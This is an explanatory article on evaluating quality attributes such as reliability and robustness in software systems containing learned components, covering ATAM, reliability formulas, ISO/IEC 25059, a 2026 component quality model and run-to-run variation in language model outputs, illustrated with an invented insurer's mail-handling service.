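# Evaluating quality attributes of systems that contain learned components

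## What are quality attributes, and how is an architecture evaluated against them?

A quality attribute is a measurable property of a system beyond its functions, such as reliability, safety, latency (how long a response takes) or maintainability. Two payroll programs can compute identical salaries and still differ in all of these. For example, one may respond in a second and the other in a minute, and a change in tax law may take one team an hour to implement and the other a week. Much of the difference comes from the architecture, which consists of the system's parts, the job each part does, and the connections through which the parts exchange data and control. Architecture evaluation means judging whether the architecture will let the system meet its quality requirements. Architects prefer to do this early because architectural decisions are the hardest to reverse once the system exists.

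The running example is an invented insurer that uses a three-part service to handle customers' letters. A reader turns each scanned page into text and extracts the policy number and the claim. A router classifies the letter by type of case and passes it to the matching process. A payment module, which programmers wrote as explicit rules, determines what the policy covers and makes the payment. The reader and the router are learned components, meaning that their behaviour was fitted to data (here, old letters and what clerks did with them) rather than written as rules. A learned component can be as small as a spam filter or as large as a language model.

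### Quality attribute scenarios

The requirement "The service must be reliable" gives an evaluator nothing to check. Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000) complain in *ATAM*, a report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that requirements documents are full of such sentences, when they mention quality at all. They argue that a demand for a "modifiable and robust" architecture has no operational meaning because no observation could show that an architecture fails to meet it.

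The usual remedy is the quality attribute scenario, a testable requirement in six parts. Len Bass and colleagues at the same institute coined the term, according to arc42's *Specify quality requirements*, a guide for practitioners. Here is one for the insurer's payment module, which is conventional software:

| Part | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what causes the event | A hardware fault in the data centre |
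| Stimulus | The event itself | The server running the payment module crashes |
| Environment | The conditions at the time | Normal load on a working day |
| Artefact | The part of the system affected | The payment module |
| Response | What the system should do | A backup server takes over and alerts the operator |
| Response measure | The test of success | Takeover within five seconds, with no payment lost or made twice |

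An engineer can now switch off a server and time the response. The environment row matters because a takeover that takes five seconds on an ordinary day may take a minute when a storm has just brought in ten thousand claims. Writing all six parts for every requirement takes effort, and arc42 warns that the full template can be impractical. Shorter versions work as long as they keep the stimulus, the conditions and the measure.

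To meet this scenario, the architect might add the backup server and a heartbeat, a signal that the main server sends every second so that a missing signal indicates a crash. Each is a tactic, a design decision meant to improve one quality attribute. Tactics also affect other attributes. A backup server costs money, and keeping its copy of the accounts up to date slows every payment a little.

### From SAAM to ATAM

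*SAAM* (Kazman, Bass, Abowd and colleagues, 1994) proposed the Software Architecture Analysis Method, the first scenario-based evaluation method, which grew out of a dispute about user-interface tools. The tools' designers claimed that programs built with them were easy to modify, but they each described the architecture in their own terms, so nobody could compare the claims. In this method, the evaluator divides the domain into standard functions, maps those functions onto each architecture's structure, chooses the quality attributes of interest and concrete tasks that test them, and judges how well each architecture supports each task.

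*SAAM* applies its method to three tools, Serpent, Chiron and Garnet, with two tasks: replacing the toolkit that draws windows and buttons, and adding one option to a menu. Serpent isolates the code that controls the dialogue with the user, so the menu change had an obvious place to go, but nothing in its structure made it easier to change the toolkit. Garnet's structure supported the toolkit change but not the menu change. Chiron supported both, though for the menu change the evaluators had to make an assumption about where the dialogue code would be. Teams that expect to change toolkits should therefore rank Serpent and Garnet differently from teams that expect to rework menus. *SAAM* concludes that no architecture is good or bad in itself, only for an organisation's particular needs. The evaluators judged the tools by reading their designs, without making the changes and counting the hours,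 and the paper acknowledges that it offers no metrics.

As first demonstrated, SAAM evaluated one attribute at a time. Its successor, the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), evaluates several together, on the grounds that a team optimising one attribute in isolation will not notice the effect on the others. *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (Kazman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) gave an early account, and the 2000 report sets out the method in nine steps.

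In steps 1 to 3, the leader of the evaluation team presents the method to the stakeholders, the project manager presents the business goals, and the architect presents the design. The stakeholders may include customers, users, developers, testers and maintainers. In step 4, the architect names the main approaches in the design, such as a client-server split or duplicated processors, and the team records them but does not analyse them yet.

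Step 5 produces a utility tree. The root stands for the overall goodness of the system, the branches for quality attributes, the smaller branches for aspects of those attributes, and the leaves for scenarios. Each scenario gets two ratings of high, medium or low, one for how much it matters to the system's success and one for how hard the architects expect it to be to achieve. Kazman and colleagues use only three levels because they found that stakeholders cannot reliably make finer distinctions. Building the tree can change what stakeholders think they want. In the report's sample tree, they began with security and modifiability as the driving concerns and had added performance and availability by the end.

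In step 6, the analysis itself, the architect traces the highest-graded scenarios through the components while the evaluators ask questions such as how the system detects a failure, which processes compete for the same resource, and what happens if two requests arrive at once. In one worked example, a switch must remain available 99.9999% of the time despite processor failures. The design had a backup processor with different hardware and a different operating system, a heartbeat, a watchdog timer and a way to reroute traffic. It could detect a failure within two seconds and complete the takeover in four seconds at worst. But it had no backup data channel, which the evaluators recorded as a threat to the availability target. That target allows about 32 seconds of outage a year, so eight four-second takeovers would use up the allowance even if everything else worked perfectly.

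The steps so far mainly reflect the architects' view. In step 7, the whole group of stakeholders proposes scenarios, including ordinary uses, expected growth, and deliberately extreme cases such as losing half the servers. Each person then gets votes equal to 30% of the number of scenarios, rounded up, so with eighteen scenarios everyone gets six votes. The team compares the scenarios that receive the most votes with the utility tree, and a mismatch often exposes a concern that the architects had overlooked. In step 8, the team repeats the analysis using these scenarios as test cases. If it finds much that is new, the earlier analysis missed something, and the team returns to step 4. In step 9, the team presents its findings.

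In practice, a small group runs through the early steps in a day, spends some weeks filling gaps in the documentation, and then meets the larger group for about two days. Kazman and colleagues report evaluations with three to fifty stakeholders. *A Case Study in Applying the ATAM* describes a mid-2000 evaluation for one client, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Versions of the ATAM for AI agents came much later.

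The main outputs are lists of risks, sensitivity points and trade-off points. A risk is an architectural decision that may cause problems or that nobody has made yet, such as what the insurer should do with a letter that the reader cannot decipher. A sensitivity point is a property of the design that strongly affects some quality measure. The router's accuracy is an example, because the share of correctly handled letters depends on it. A trade-off point is a property that strongly affects two or more quality attributes. Stronger encryption improves security but lengthens processing time, and for the insurer, a higher scanning resolution may help the reader but slows the service.

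The team also writes down non-risks, which are decisions that look sound under stated assumptions. In one example from the report, a one-second deadline seems safe given that messages arrive once a second, each takes under 30 milliseconds to process, and only one other process has higher priority. If any of those facts changes, someone has to justify the judgement again. Recording non-risks may be the most useful part of ATAM for a system with learned components, because many of the system's assumptions concern data that other people produce.

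Kazman and colleagues consider an ATAM evaluation successful if it finds where trouble is likely. They say the method does not try to predict quality precisely, because an early design contains too little information. When a requirement specifies a number, as reliability requirements usually do, the evaluator also needs a calculation.

### Predicting reliability from the parts

Reliability is the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated period or unit of work. For the insurer, the natural unit is one letter, and each letter is a demand, an occasion on which the system has to do its job. Suppose tests have shown that the reader gets 98% of letters right, the router 95%, and the payment module 99.99%.

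These parts are in series: a letter comes out right only if all three succeed. The reliability of a series is the product of the reliabilities of its parts,

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

and for the insurer that gives 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.9999, or about 93.1%. Out of a thousand letters, some 69 would go wrong. The sections that follow test this figure from several directions.

The product rule is also called Lusser's law. A handbook on the website of the US Navy's Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) traces it to the German V-1 missile of the Second World War, whose engineers drew on a theory of Eric Pieruschka's. Under the rule, a long chain of reliable parts can make an unreliable system. A hundred parts in series, each 99% reliable, all work together only about 37% of the time. The rule also shows which improvements would help most. A perfect payment module would raise the insurer's figure by less than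 a hundredth of a percentage point, whereas a router as good as the reader would raise it to 96.0%.

NIST, the US standards institute, lists three assumptions behind the series model in its reliability handbook. Each component works or fails independently of the others, the system fails as soon as one component does, and the reliability of each component is known. For the insurer, independence means that the router is no more likely to fail on letters the reader gets wrong than on other letters. The second assumption excludes component failures that do no harm, such as a misspelt street name that has no effect on the payment.

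Parts can also stand in parallel, so that the system works as long as at least one of them does. All of them must fail for the system to fail, so here the failure probabilities multiply:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

Two routers that are each 95% reliable would both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of letters. The pair would be 99.75% reliable, and this one extra part would raise the reliability of the whole service to 97.7%. A common variant requires at least r of n parts to work. For example, with three such routers and a majority vote, at least two would be right on 99.3% of letters.

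A spare may instead stay switched off until the working unit fails. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer lasts 30 months on average and has a constant failure rate. The computer has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. Adding a second computer on standby raises the chance that one is still working to 81%, while the parallel formula gives about 70% for two computers that run from the start. The 81% figure holds only if the spare does not age while it waits and the switch always works.

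Independence matters even more in the parallel model than in the series model, and two routers trained on the same old letters may well fail on the same ones. The parallel model also assumes that the system can use whichever part is working. This is easy with pumps, since a failed pump delivers no water. But a router that chooses the wrong department produces a label that looks just like a correct one, so when two routers disagree, something else has to decide between them.

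Conventional software already fits the parallel model badly. Stafford and McGregor, in *Issues in Predicting the Reliability of Composed Components*, point out that programs do not wear out. A program fails when an input reaches faulty code, and every copy then fails in the same way. Running a second copy of the payment module on another server therefore protects against a server crash but not against a mistake in the payment rules.

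### Weighting by use

If failure depends on the input, reliability depends on who uses the system and for what. The operational profile is the probability distribution of a system's inputs and operating conditions in use. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) recommended using it to guide testing and divide development effort, so that the functions people use most get the most attention. The insurer's profile would give the shares of typed and handwritten letters, of claims and complaints, and of letters in each language.

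Path-based models bring the profile into the arithmetic. Goševa-Popstojanova, Trivedi and Mathur (2000), in *How Different Architecture Based Software Reliability Models Are Related?*, describe the simplest, which Martin Shooman published in 1976. List the paths that execution can take, find the frequency fᵢ of each path and its failure probability qᵢ, and add up the products:

Q = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + fₘqₘ

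Suppose a fifth of the insurer's customers type their message into a web form. Those messages don't need the reader, so they pass only through the router and the payment module, and 95.0% of them are handled correctly. The other four fifths take the full route, where 93.1% are handled correctly. Weighted by use, the service is 93.5% reliable. If the web form's share grew to three fifths, reliability would rise to 94.2% even if no component changed.

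The frequencies and path reliabilities can be estimated from test runs. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2013) describes the approach of Krishnamurthy and Mathur, who run a set of test cases, record which components each test passes through, multiply the component reliabilities along each trace, and average the results over the tests. The average reflects real use only as well as the mix of tests does.

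Loops cause difficulty, because a path that can repeat has no fixed length. State-based models such as Cheung's handle this by treating the program as a Markov chain, in which the next component depends only on the current one. Suppose the router sends a random tenth of letters back for a fresh scan. Write x for the probability that a letter entering the reader comes out right in the end. It must pass the reader and the router, and then either start again or go on to payment, so

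x = 0.98 × 0.95 × (0.1x + 0.9 × 0.9999)

which gives x of about 92.4%. The rescans lower the predicted reliability, since each pass through the reader and router counts as a new chance to fail. An engineer would object that the purpose of a rescan is to repair a bad first reading. The objection is fair, and the model cannot represent it: any failure is final, and a component behaves the same on every visit. Pai notes that the path-based approach has to adjust for the same problem, because several passes through one component are not independent trials.

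An architect can use all these models before the system exists, to compare designs or to find the component that matters most, but their inputs are a weak point. Pai observes that most of the models take component reliabilities as given and ignore how to obtain them. He also considers it unrealistic to assume that components fail independently, even in ordinary software, because one component can pass an error to another and cause both to fail. Stafford and McGregor add that a supplier measures a component's reliability under one profile, over one interval and with one definition of failure, and that all three may be different for the buyer.

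Stafford and McGregor planned to compare the product rule's predictions with the observed failures of 30 applications assembled from audio-processing components, each run 100 times. They could not wait for natural faults, so they made each component fail at random at a preset rate. Failures generated by separate random draws are independent by construction, so such an experiment can check the arithmetic and the tooling but cannot show that real components fail independently. They acknowledged that it would not validate a reliability theory, and they expected the predictions to be accurate because of the design.

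### When a part is learned

A conventional failure is a departure from a specification. The payment module's specification is the policy terms. The router has no such specification, because no document classifies every possible letter as a complaint or a claim. Its 95% is therefore the rate at which it agrees with clerks on a particular set of letters, which changes the meaning of the number that goes into the product. Four further terms describe what else can go wrong with that number.

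Run-to-run variation is a difference in output when a system receives the same input again. If the router is a language model, it may file a letter as a claim on Monday and an identical letter as a complaint on Tuesday, so evaluators can no longer assume that software always fails in the same way.

Failure correlation is the tendency of two components to fail on the same demands. For example, a faded fax is hard for one component to read, and the resulting garbled text is hard for another to route.

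Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, the insurer might measure its reader on typed letters and then buy a competitor whose customers mostly write by hand. The 98% figure would still be correct for the typed letters, but it might not hold for the handwritten ones.

Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic, and more testing can reduce only the epistemic kind. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the system or its environment. For example, however many letters the insurer has studied, it cannot predict whether the next one will have coffee spilt over the policy number. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the 98% rests on 500 test letters, the reader's true rate on letters of that kind could plausibly be a point higher or lower, and testing 5,000 letters would narrow that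 range.

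## What must a quality requirement say when a component is learned?

Testers can check the payment module against the policy terms, but the router has no such specification. If a customer asks why the money has not arrived after six weeks and the router labels the letter a complaint, two experienced clerks might disagree about whether the label is right.

Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, draws the same contrast between two functions. One computes tax deductions, and its description refers the programmer to the relevant part of the US tax code. The other is described as returning the text spoken in an audio file, which names the task but gives no way to tell whether an implementation is correct. Kästner argues that developers use machine learning because they do not know how to specify such functions.

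Many letters have an obvious right answer, and the router will mislabel some of those too. Each wrong label is an error, but unlike a wrong payment, it does not prove a defect, because nobody expected the router to be right every time. ISO's *Software engineering* (2022), a draft of the international quality standard for AI systems, accepts that probabilistic methods have a certain error rate and concludes that evaluators have to measure correctness and incorrectness carefully.

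The router's team can therefore promise only a rate over many letters, so the router's contract with the rest of the service is statistical. If the true accuracy is 95%, a random thousand letters will usually contain between 37 and 63 errors. One misrouted letter is compatible with that contract, but 80 in a thousand would be strong evidence of a breach. Because some labels will be wrong, the contract also requires that whoever receives the letters has a way to notice a misrouted one and send it back.

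The old letters, with the clerks' labels attached, can serve as a specification for the letters in the collection, because a tester can mark the component's label for each one right or wrong. *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes, 2022) reports a version of this idea, in which the trained model is itself a specification learned from data. But the insurer wants to know about next month's letters, and the collection supports only a statistical inference about those.

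### Other assumptions that fail

An evaluator can test the payment module once and rely on the result until someone changes the code or the server it runs on. That may not work for a learned component, which may keep learning during operation or choose its output partly at random. Even if the insurer freezes the router, customers can change their behavior in response to it. Kästner describes conference speakers who adjust their pronunciation to avoid mistakes by an automatic transcriber. The insurer's customers might likewise discover that the word "complaint" gets a faster reply and start using it in every letter.

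Engineers also rely on testing parts separately. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) compares a neural network with a car. Engineers understand what the battery and the motor do, so they can test each one, trace a failure to it and add a spare. The layers of a network have no such understandable roles, and adding a layer does not make the network safer. Whole components are also harder to separate. If the router learned from text produced by the old reader, it may have adapted to that reader's typical mistakes, so a more accurate reader could make the router perform worse.

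The methods in the previous section also assume that a system's structure is fixed before use. They trace a scenario through a diagram of components, or list the possible paths and attach a frequency to each. This assumption fails for an agent, which is a language model that decides which tools to call and in what order. An agent handling the insurer's mail might look up a policy, write to the customer for a missing date and then read the letter again, although no architect specified that sequence. Nobody can list all the possible paths in advance, but the insurer can still set requirements for the outcome, and limits such as a maximum payment without a clerk's approval.

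### Six entries for a testable requirement

"The router is 95% accurate" contains a number, but two honest testers could still reach opposite verdicts on it. One might use typed letters and the other handwritten ones. A testable version needs six entries:

| Entry | Question it settles | Example for the router |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which inputs count? | A random sample of the last three months' post, as the current reader transcribes it |
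| Measure | How does a tester score the output? | Of the letters the router labels, the share whose label matches the one two senior clerks agree on, with a third clerk settling disputes |
| Threshold | What score is enough? | At least 95% overall and at least 90% for handwritten letters |
| Confidence | How strong must the evidence be? | 95% confidence that the true rate reaches each threshold |
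| Operating conditions | When does the promise apply? | Letters in English, scanned at 300 dots per inch, with the current list of case types |
| Behaviour outside them | What happens otherwise? | The router passes the letter to a clerk without a label, and no more than 8% of all post may go this way |

The population has to include the reader's mistakes, because the router would score better on clean transcripts, which it never receives in practice. The measure depends on the clerks. If they disagree on 7% of letters, part of the router's score reflects how the third clerk breaks ties.

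The threshold should come from what the whole service needs. If the insurer wants 95% of letters handled correctly, the router's accuracy must be at least 0.95 / (0.98 × 0.9999), or about 97%, by the product rule, assuming independent failures. The 95% in the table is too low for that goal. For a safety requirement, the threshold comes from a hazard analysis instead.

Some thresholds follow from business or physics. *Quality Attributes of ML Components*, a later chapter of Kästner's book, describes a fraud-detection service that earns a small fee per transaction and cannot spend more than $0.001 on each prediction. A system that analyses video at 25 frames a second has 40 milliseconds to process each frame. Designers can discard any model that breaks such a limit before they compare the others. The chapter also recommends looking for a baseline accuracy below which the model is not useful.

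The confidence entry raises the score needed to pass. A router whose true accuracy is just under 95% would get 950 or more of 1,000 test letters right about half the time. To give the insurer 95% confidence that it meets the overall threshold, the router has to get at least 962 right.

Without the 8% limit in the last row, a router could meet the accuracy threshold by sending nearly everything to the clerks. Sicking and colleagues describe a factory where a model inspects products and hands doubtful ones to a human. The plant wants as much automation as possible while fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave with a defect. In another of their examples, a hospital requires that a model not outline structures in a scan unless it is 99.5% certain. The hospital's requirement, unlike the factory's, includes no automation goal, so a model that never produced an outline would satisfy it. The hospital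 also relies on the model's own estimate of its certainty, so someone has to check that outlines with 99.5% certainty are right about 99.5% of the time. According to Sicking and colleagues, the team must turn such statements into measurable acceptance criteria before it chooses a technique for estimating uncertainty.

Even a complete set of entries for accuracy leaves out many other concerns. Villamizar and colleagues list 45, grouped under objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. They include who answers for an unexpected result and how strongly the system pushes users to follow a prediction. In a focus group, eight professionals with experience of such systems recognised many of the concerns as relevant, though they had not been explicitly aware of them before. This suggests that a checklist can remind teams of concerns they would otherwise overlook, but the focus group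 did not test whether using one leads to better systems.

### The 2026 quality model for components

A more recent checklist tries to separate what a team can test on the learned component from what it can test only on the whole system. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, published in February, define 30 attributes in seven categories. The right-hand column applies each category to the insurer:

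| Category | Attributes | A question about the router |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | Analysability, monitorability, testability, understandability | Does it log enough for staff to notice a fall in accuracy? |
| Confidence | Explainability, functional correctness, interpretability | Does it reach the accuracy that the service needs? |
| Consistency | Repeatability, reproducibility | Does an equivalent letter get an equivalent label? |
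| Continued operation | Deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilisation, robustness, time behaviour | Does it keep up on a stormy day? |
| Maintenance and evolution | Domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability | Can the team retrain it when a new product is launched? |
| Responsible AI | Compliance, economic risk, fairness, health and safety risk, inclusivity, societal and ethical risk | Does it misroute letters by non-native speakers more often? |
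| Security and privacy | Privacy, resistance | Can a customer word a letter so as to jump the queue? |

Lewis and colleagues sorted 163 attributes from three ISO standards and two earlier studies into 80 groups. Four people, two with a background in software engineering and two in data science, then labelled each group as testable on the component, as belonging to the system but imposing a requirement on the component, or as testable only on the system. A group could receive more than one label. The four judged 44 groups testable on the component, and 40 of those also carried requirements from the system. After merging and discussion, 30 attributes remained. Initial agreement among the four was only moderate (Fleiss kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the boundary between component and system is partly a matter of judgement.

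The model is meant to guide a negotiation between architects and developers. Architects divide the system into components and derive each learned component's requirements from the system's own. The developers test the component against these requirements and report the results to the architects, who may find that the requirements were unrealistic. Co-existence, for example, is the ability of a product to share its environment and resources with other products without harming them. The router's developers cannot test this on the router alone, but the architects can turn it into limits on the router's memory use and response time. Lewis and colleagues also classify scalability as a property of the system, which translates into requirements that the component be fast and easy to deploy.

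A survey to validate the model, sent to invited practitioners in August and September 2025, received 22 complete responses. More than half of the respondents knew about quality attributes only from reading, if at all. They gave 128 answers to an open question about which properties they test. Accuracy and related properties made up about 19% of these answers, and latency, bias and the quality of inference about 6% each. Respondents rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important of the 30 attributes, and resistance to malicious use as the hardest to test. All 22 agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes during testing reveals more problems, and more varied ones, before production.

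That unanimity is weak evidence. The respondents gave opinions about quality attributes in general, and nobody compared teams that used this model with teams that did not. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and plan a larger evaluation and a study of users. The open question also covered what respondents "do (or should)" test, so the answers mix what they test with what they think they should test. Accuracy's share in daily practice could be higher than 19%.

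The model also leaves the six entries of a requirement, including the population and the threshold, for the team to fill in. For instance, it defines functional correctness as the capability to meet whatever correctness requirement the system imposes.

### ISO/IEC 25059

The main alternative is ISO/IEC 25059, which extends ISO/IEC 25010, the general standard for software product quality, to AI systems. Only the first edition, ISO's *Software engineering* (2023), has been published. It appeared in June 2023, and ISO has marked it for revision. National standards bodies voted on a draft second edition between December 2025 and March 2026. ISO's *Software engineering* page for the new edition lists the vote as closed, and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* already refers to a final draft. Contracts and audits should therefore cite the 2023 text for now.

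CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), the draft second edition as the European standards body CEN circulated it, adds six items to the general list for software products. Five of them were already in the first edition:

- functional adaptability, the ability to learn from data or from earlier actions and use that in later predictions
- user controllability, the ability of a user to step in in good time
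- intervenability, the ability of an operator to step in and prevent harm
- transparency, the communication of appropriate information to stakeholders
- robustness, the ability to stay correct in all circumstances

The sixth, environmental sustainability, is new. The draft also adds a separate model for AI services, including how to trace a service's outcomes back to users' needs. It keeps the note that the first edition added to functional correctness, that AI systems do not usually provide it in all observed circumstances.

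Lewis and colleagues object that the standard mixes attributes of systems with attributes of components, so a model developer will find many items in it that no test of the model can settle. The objection is fair for a developer, but the standard is meant to describe AI systems, and an architect needs the system-level items. The insurer could use ISO/IEC 25059 to check that the requirements for the whole service are complete, and the 2026 model to write the part that goes to the router's developers. In *Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems*, Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2021) had already urged teams to state which entity each quality belongs to, since completeness may be a property of the training data and correctness a property of the trained model.

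The definitions of robustness differ more sharply. In the draft standard, a robust system keeps its functional correctness "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could establish. In the 2026 model, a robust component keeps it under specified fault modes or conditions. An evaluator can test that, for instance by adding coffee stains to a thousand scans. Setting a target for functional adaptability also takes care, because more of it is not always better. According to the draft, a system that learns from its own earlier choices can make unhelpful outcomes more likely.

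Neither edition sets numbers. ISO's *Systems and software engineering*, a companion project still under development, will supply measures for the attributes and replace a 2024 technical specification, but the insurer would still have to choose its own thresholds.

### What the Dagstuhl seminar put first

A team with a list of 30 or more attributes still has to decide where to start. In July 2023, 25 researchers and practitioners discussed this for a week at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars. Lewis, Muccini and colleagues report in *Software Architecture and Machine Learning* that the participants prioritised evolvability, uncertainty and observability, trust and trustworthiness, and data centricity. They formed a working group for each theme but did not rank the themes.

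The participants distinguished evolvability, the ability to adapt to changed requirements, from adaptability, the ability to cope with a changed environment. They prioritized evolvability because models and data degrade, and because teams struggle to fit retraining and releasing models into the release process for the rest of the software.

The participants paired uncertainty with observability, the ability to infer a system's internal state from its output, because a component's uncertainty determines how closely operators have to watch it. Trust is people's confidence in a system, while trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to meet expectations. They wanted evidence suited to each group of stakeholders, so that trust would match trustworthiness. Data centricity, the concern for the quality and management of data, is relevant to all the other themes because poor data undermines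 them.

These priorities reflect the judgement of people in the field, and the seminar did not compare them with records of failed projects. Some are also hard to write as requirements. Uncertainty is a condition a team has to manage, and trust is an attitude of users, so neither has an obvious response measure. Observability is easier. The insurer could require that its staff learn within a week if the router's accuracy on a daily sample of 200 letters falls below 93%.

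### Old attributes under new names?

Some of the seminar's participants doubted that much was new. Anastas Stoyanovsky of Amazon argued in a talk that machine learning had changed nothing fundamental in architectural thinking, and that only the combination of quality attributes was new. Justus Bogner of the University of Stuttgart asked whether modelling the architectures of systems with learned components was "old wine in new bottles". Kästner calls the wider debate open but leans towards the same view. Engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable components and worked from vague specifications, and a learned model may be one more unreliable component.

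The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 allows a rough test of the claim. Its product model contains 46 sub-characteristics, of which 39 come unchanged from the general standard. Of the six additions, transparency, user controllability and environmental sustainability would apply equally well to a conventional payroll program. Only a few attributes in either model, such as retrainability in the 2026 model, depend on learning. The objection is therefore largely right about the names.

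It is much weaker when applied to the measures. Functional correctness is the only existing item that the draft modifies, but several others depend on it. Robustness is defined as maintaining functional correctness, and measuring reliability means counting failures, which requires a definition of a correct result. Once correctness is a rate over a population, the evidence for these attributes must also be statistical.

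For modifiability, an estimate of how long it takes to change a learned component must include the time to measure it again. Suppose the insurer starts to sell cover against cyber-attacks. In the payment module, a programmer adds the new rules and can often show from the code that the rules for burst pipes are unaffected. The router has to be retrained with newly labelled letters, which may also change its labels for letters about burst pipes, so the team has to measure it again on every kind of letter.

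## How is quality measured when the same input can give different outputs?

The router's test score can vary from run to run even when the router and the letters stay the same. Engineers can remove some of this variation but rarely all of it, so an evaluator has to know where it comes from and how to measure what remains.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

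pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A program called the decoder draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. Then the next step begins.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent with four possible next steps. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time and denies the request 2% of the time. At temperature 0.5, lookups rise to 87%. At temperature 2, they fall to 45% and denials rise to 8%.

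At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software instead always picks the highest-scoring token, which removes the random draw. The output can still vary between runs, contrary to a common assumption, because the scores themselves can differ.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He, shows how much a model's outputs can vary for the same prompt. He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 outputs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

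The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Horace He argues that the order varies mainly because the chip's workload changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the additions depends on the size of the batch. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The usual explanation was that the many cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. He argues that this is mostly wrong, because the operations a language model uses to produce text give identical results when the chip's whole workload is identical.

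He then replaced these operations with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. This is strong evidence that batch size had caused the variation by changing the order of addition. LMSYS also identifies batch size as the largest source in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), and used the same work to build a deterministic mode for the SGLang serving software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the chips also alters responses, especially in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

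Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary when a model is given the same prompt repeatedly. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia chips and one Huawei chip, 50 times per configuration, and filled the rest of each batch with random exam questions. They compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the texts diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Nearly all the variation was in tokens with a probability between about 0.1 and 0.9.

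The softmax formula explains the pattern. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but in a choice between two tokens, raising one token's score by 0.1 raises its probability from 50% to 52.5%, or from 99% to only 99.1%. Larger batches increased the variation, while the chip had almost no effect on it. Model size also had almost no effect in a separate comparison of models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

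The insurer should therefore expect labels to vary most for letters to which the router assigns similar probabilities of "claim" and "complaint". A long reply is also more likely to vary than a one-word label, because it contains more steps at which two tokens can have similar probabilities. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run might be enough to estimate a model's sensitivity, since its token probabilities show how many steps had such near-ties. Their experiments covered one chip at a time and one number format, so larger models spread over many chips may behave differently.

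An agent's behavior can also vary for reasons outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memory, time-outs, retries and the results of live database queries. One different token can change a tool call, and the result of that call then affects every later step. Fixing the seed, the random generator's starting number, makes the decoder's draws repeatable, but the data in a database can still change. A test team can replay recorded tool results to help find the cause of a failure, but to estimate what customers will experience, it also needs runs against live or realistically changing tools.

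### Two routers with the same average

Suppose the insurer compares two routers that both get 80% of labels right. The erratic router has an 80% chance of labelling any given letter correctly, independently on each run. The steady router always gets the same 80% of letters right and always gets the other 20% wrong. One run per letter cannot tell them apart, but five runs can:

| Measure | Erratic router | Steady router |
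|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 80% | 80% |
| Letters with all five runs right | 33% | 80% |
| Letters with at least one of five runs right | 99.97% | 80% |

The series and parallel formulas apply here, with runs in place of parts. If each run succeeds with probability p, all k runs succeed with probability pᵏ and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers call the averages of these probabilities over cases pass^k and pass@k, respectively. Pass^k suits a service that must handle the same kind of case correctly every day, while pass@k suits work where there is a way to recognise a good answer, such as program code with a set of tests.

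Retries help the erratic router but leave the steady one at 80%. If a clerk or a program can spot a wrong label, a second attempt raises the erratic router's success rate from 80% to 96%, and a third raises it to 99.2%. Even without a checker, a majority vote over five of its runs would be right at least 94% of the time, although the accuracy of a vote among different models depends on how strongly their failures are correlated. An advantage of the steady router is that it fails on the same letters every time, so the team can find out what those letters have in common and send them to a clerk. Retries are risky when an attempt has side effects, since an agent that tries again after a payment appeared to fail may pay twice.

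The evaluator can estimate the all-runs measure without bias by finding the share of possible five-run selections that contain no failure. If the router gets a letter right in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 252 ways to pick five of those runs contain no failure, which gives 22%. The evaluator averages this share over all letters. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power instead gives 33%, and on average this method overstates the true value.

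### Why 300 letters run ten times are not 3,000 demands

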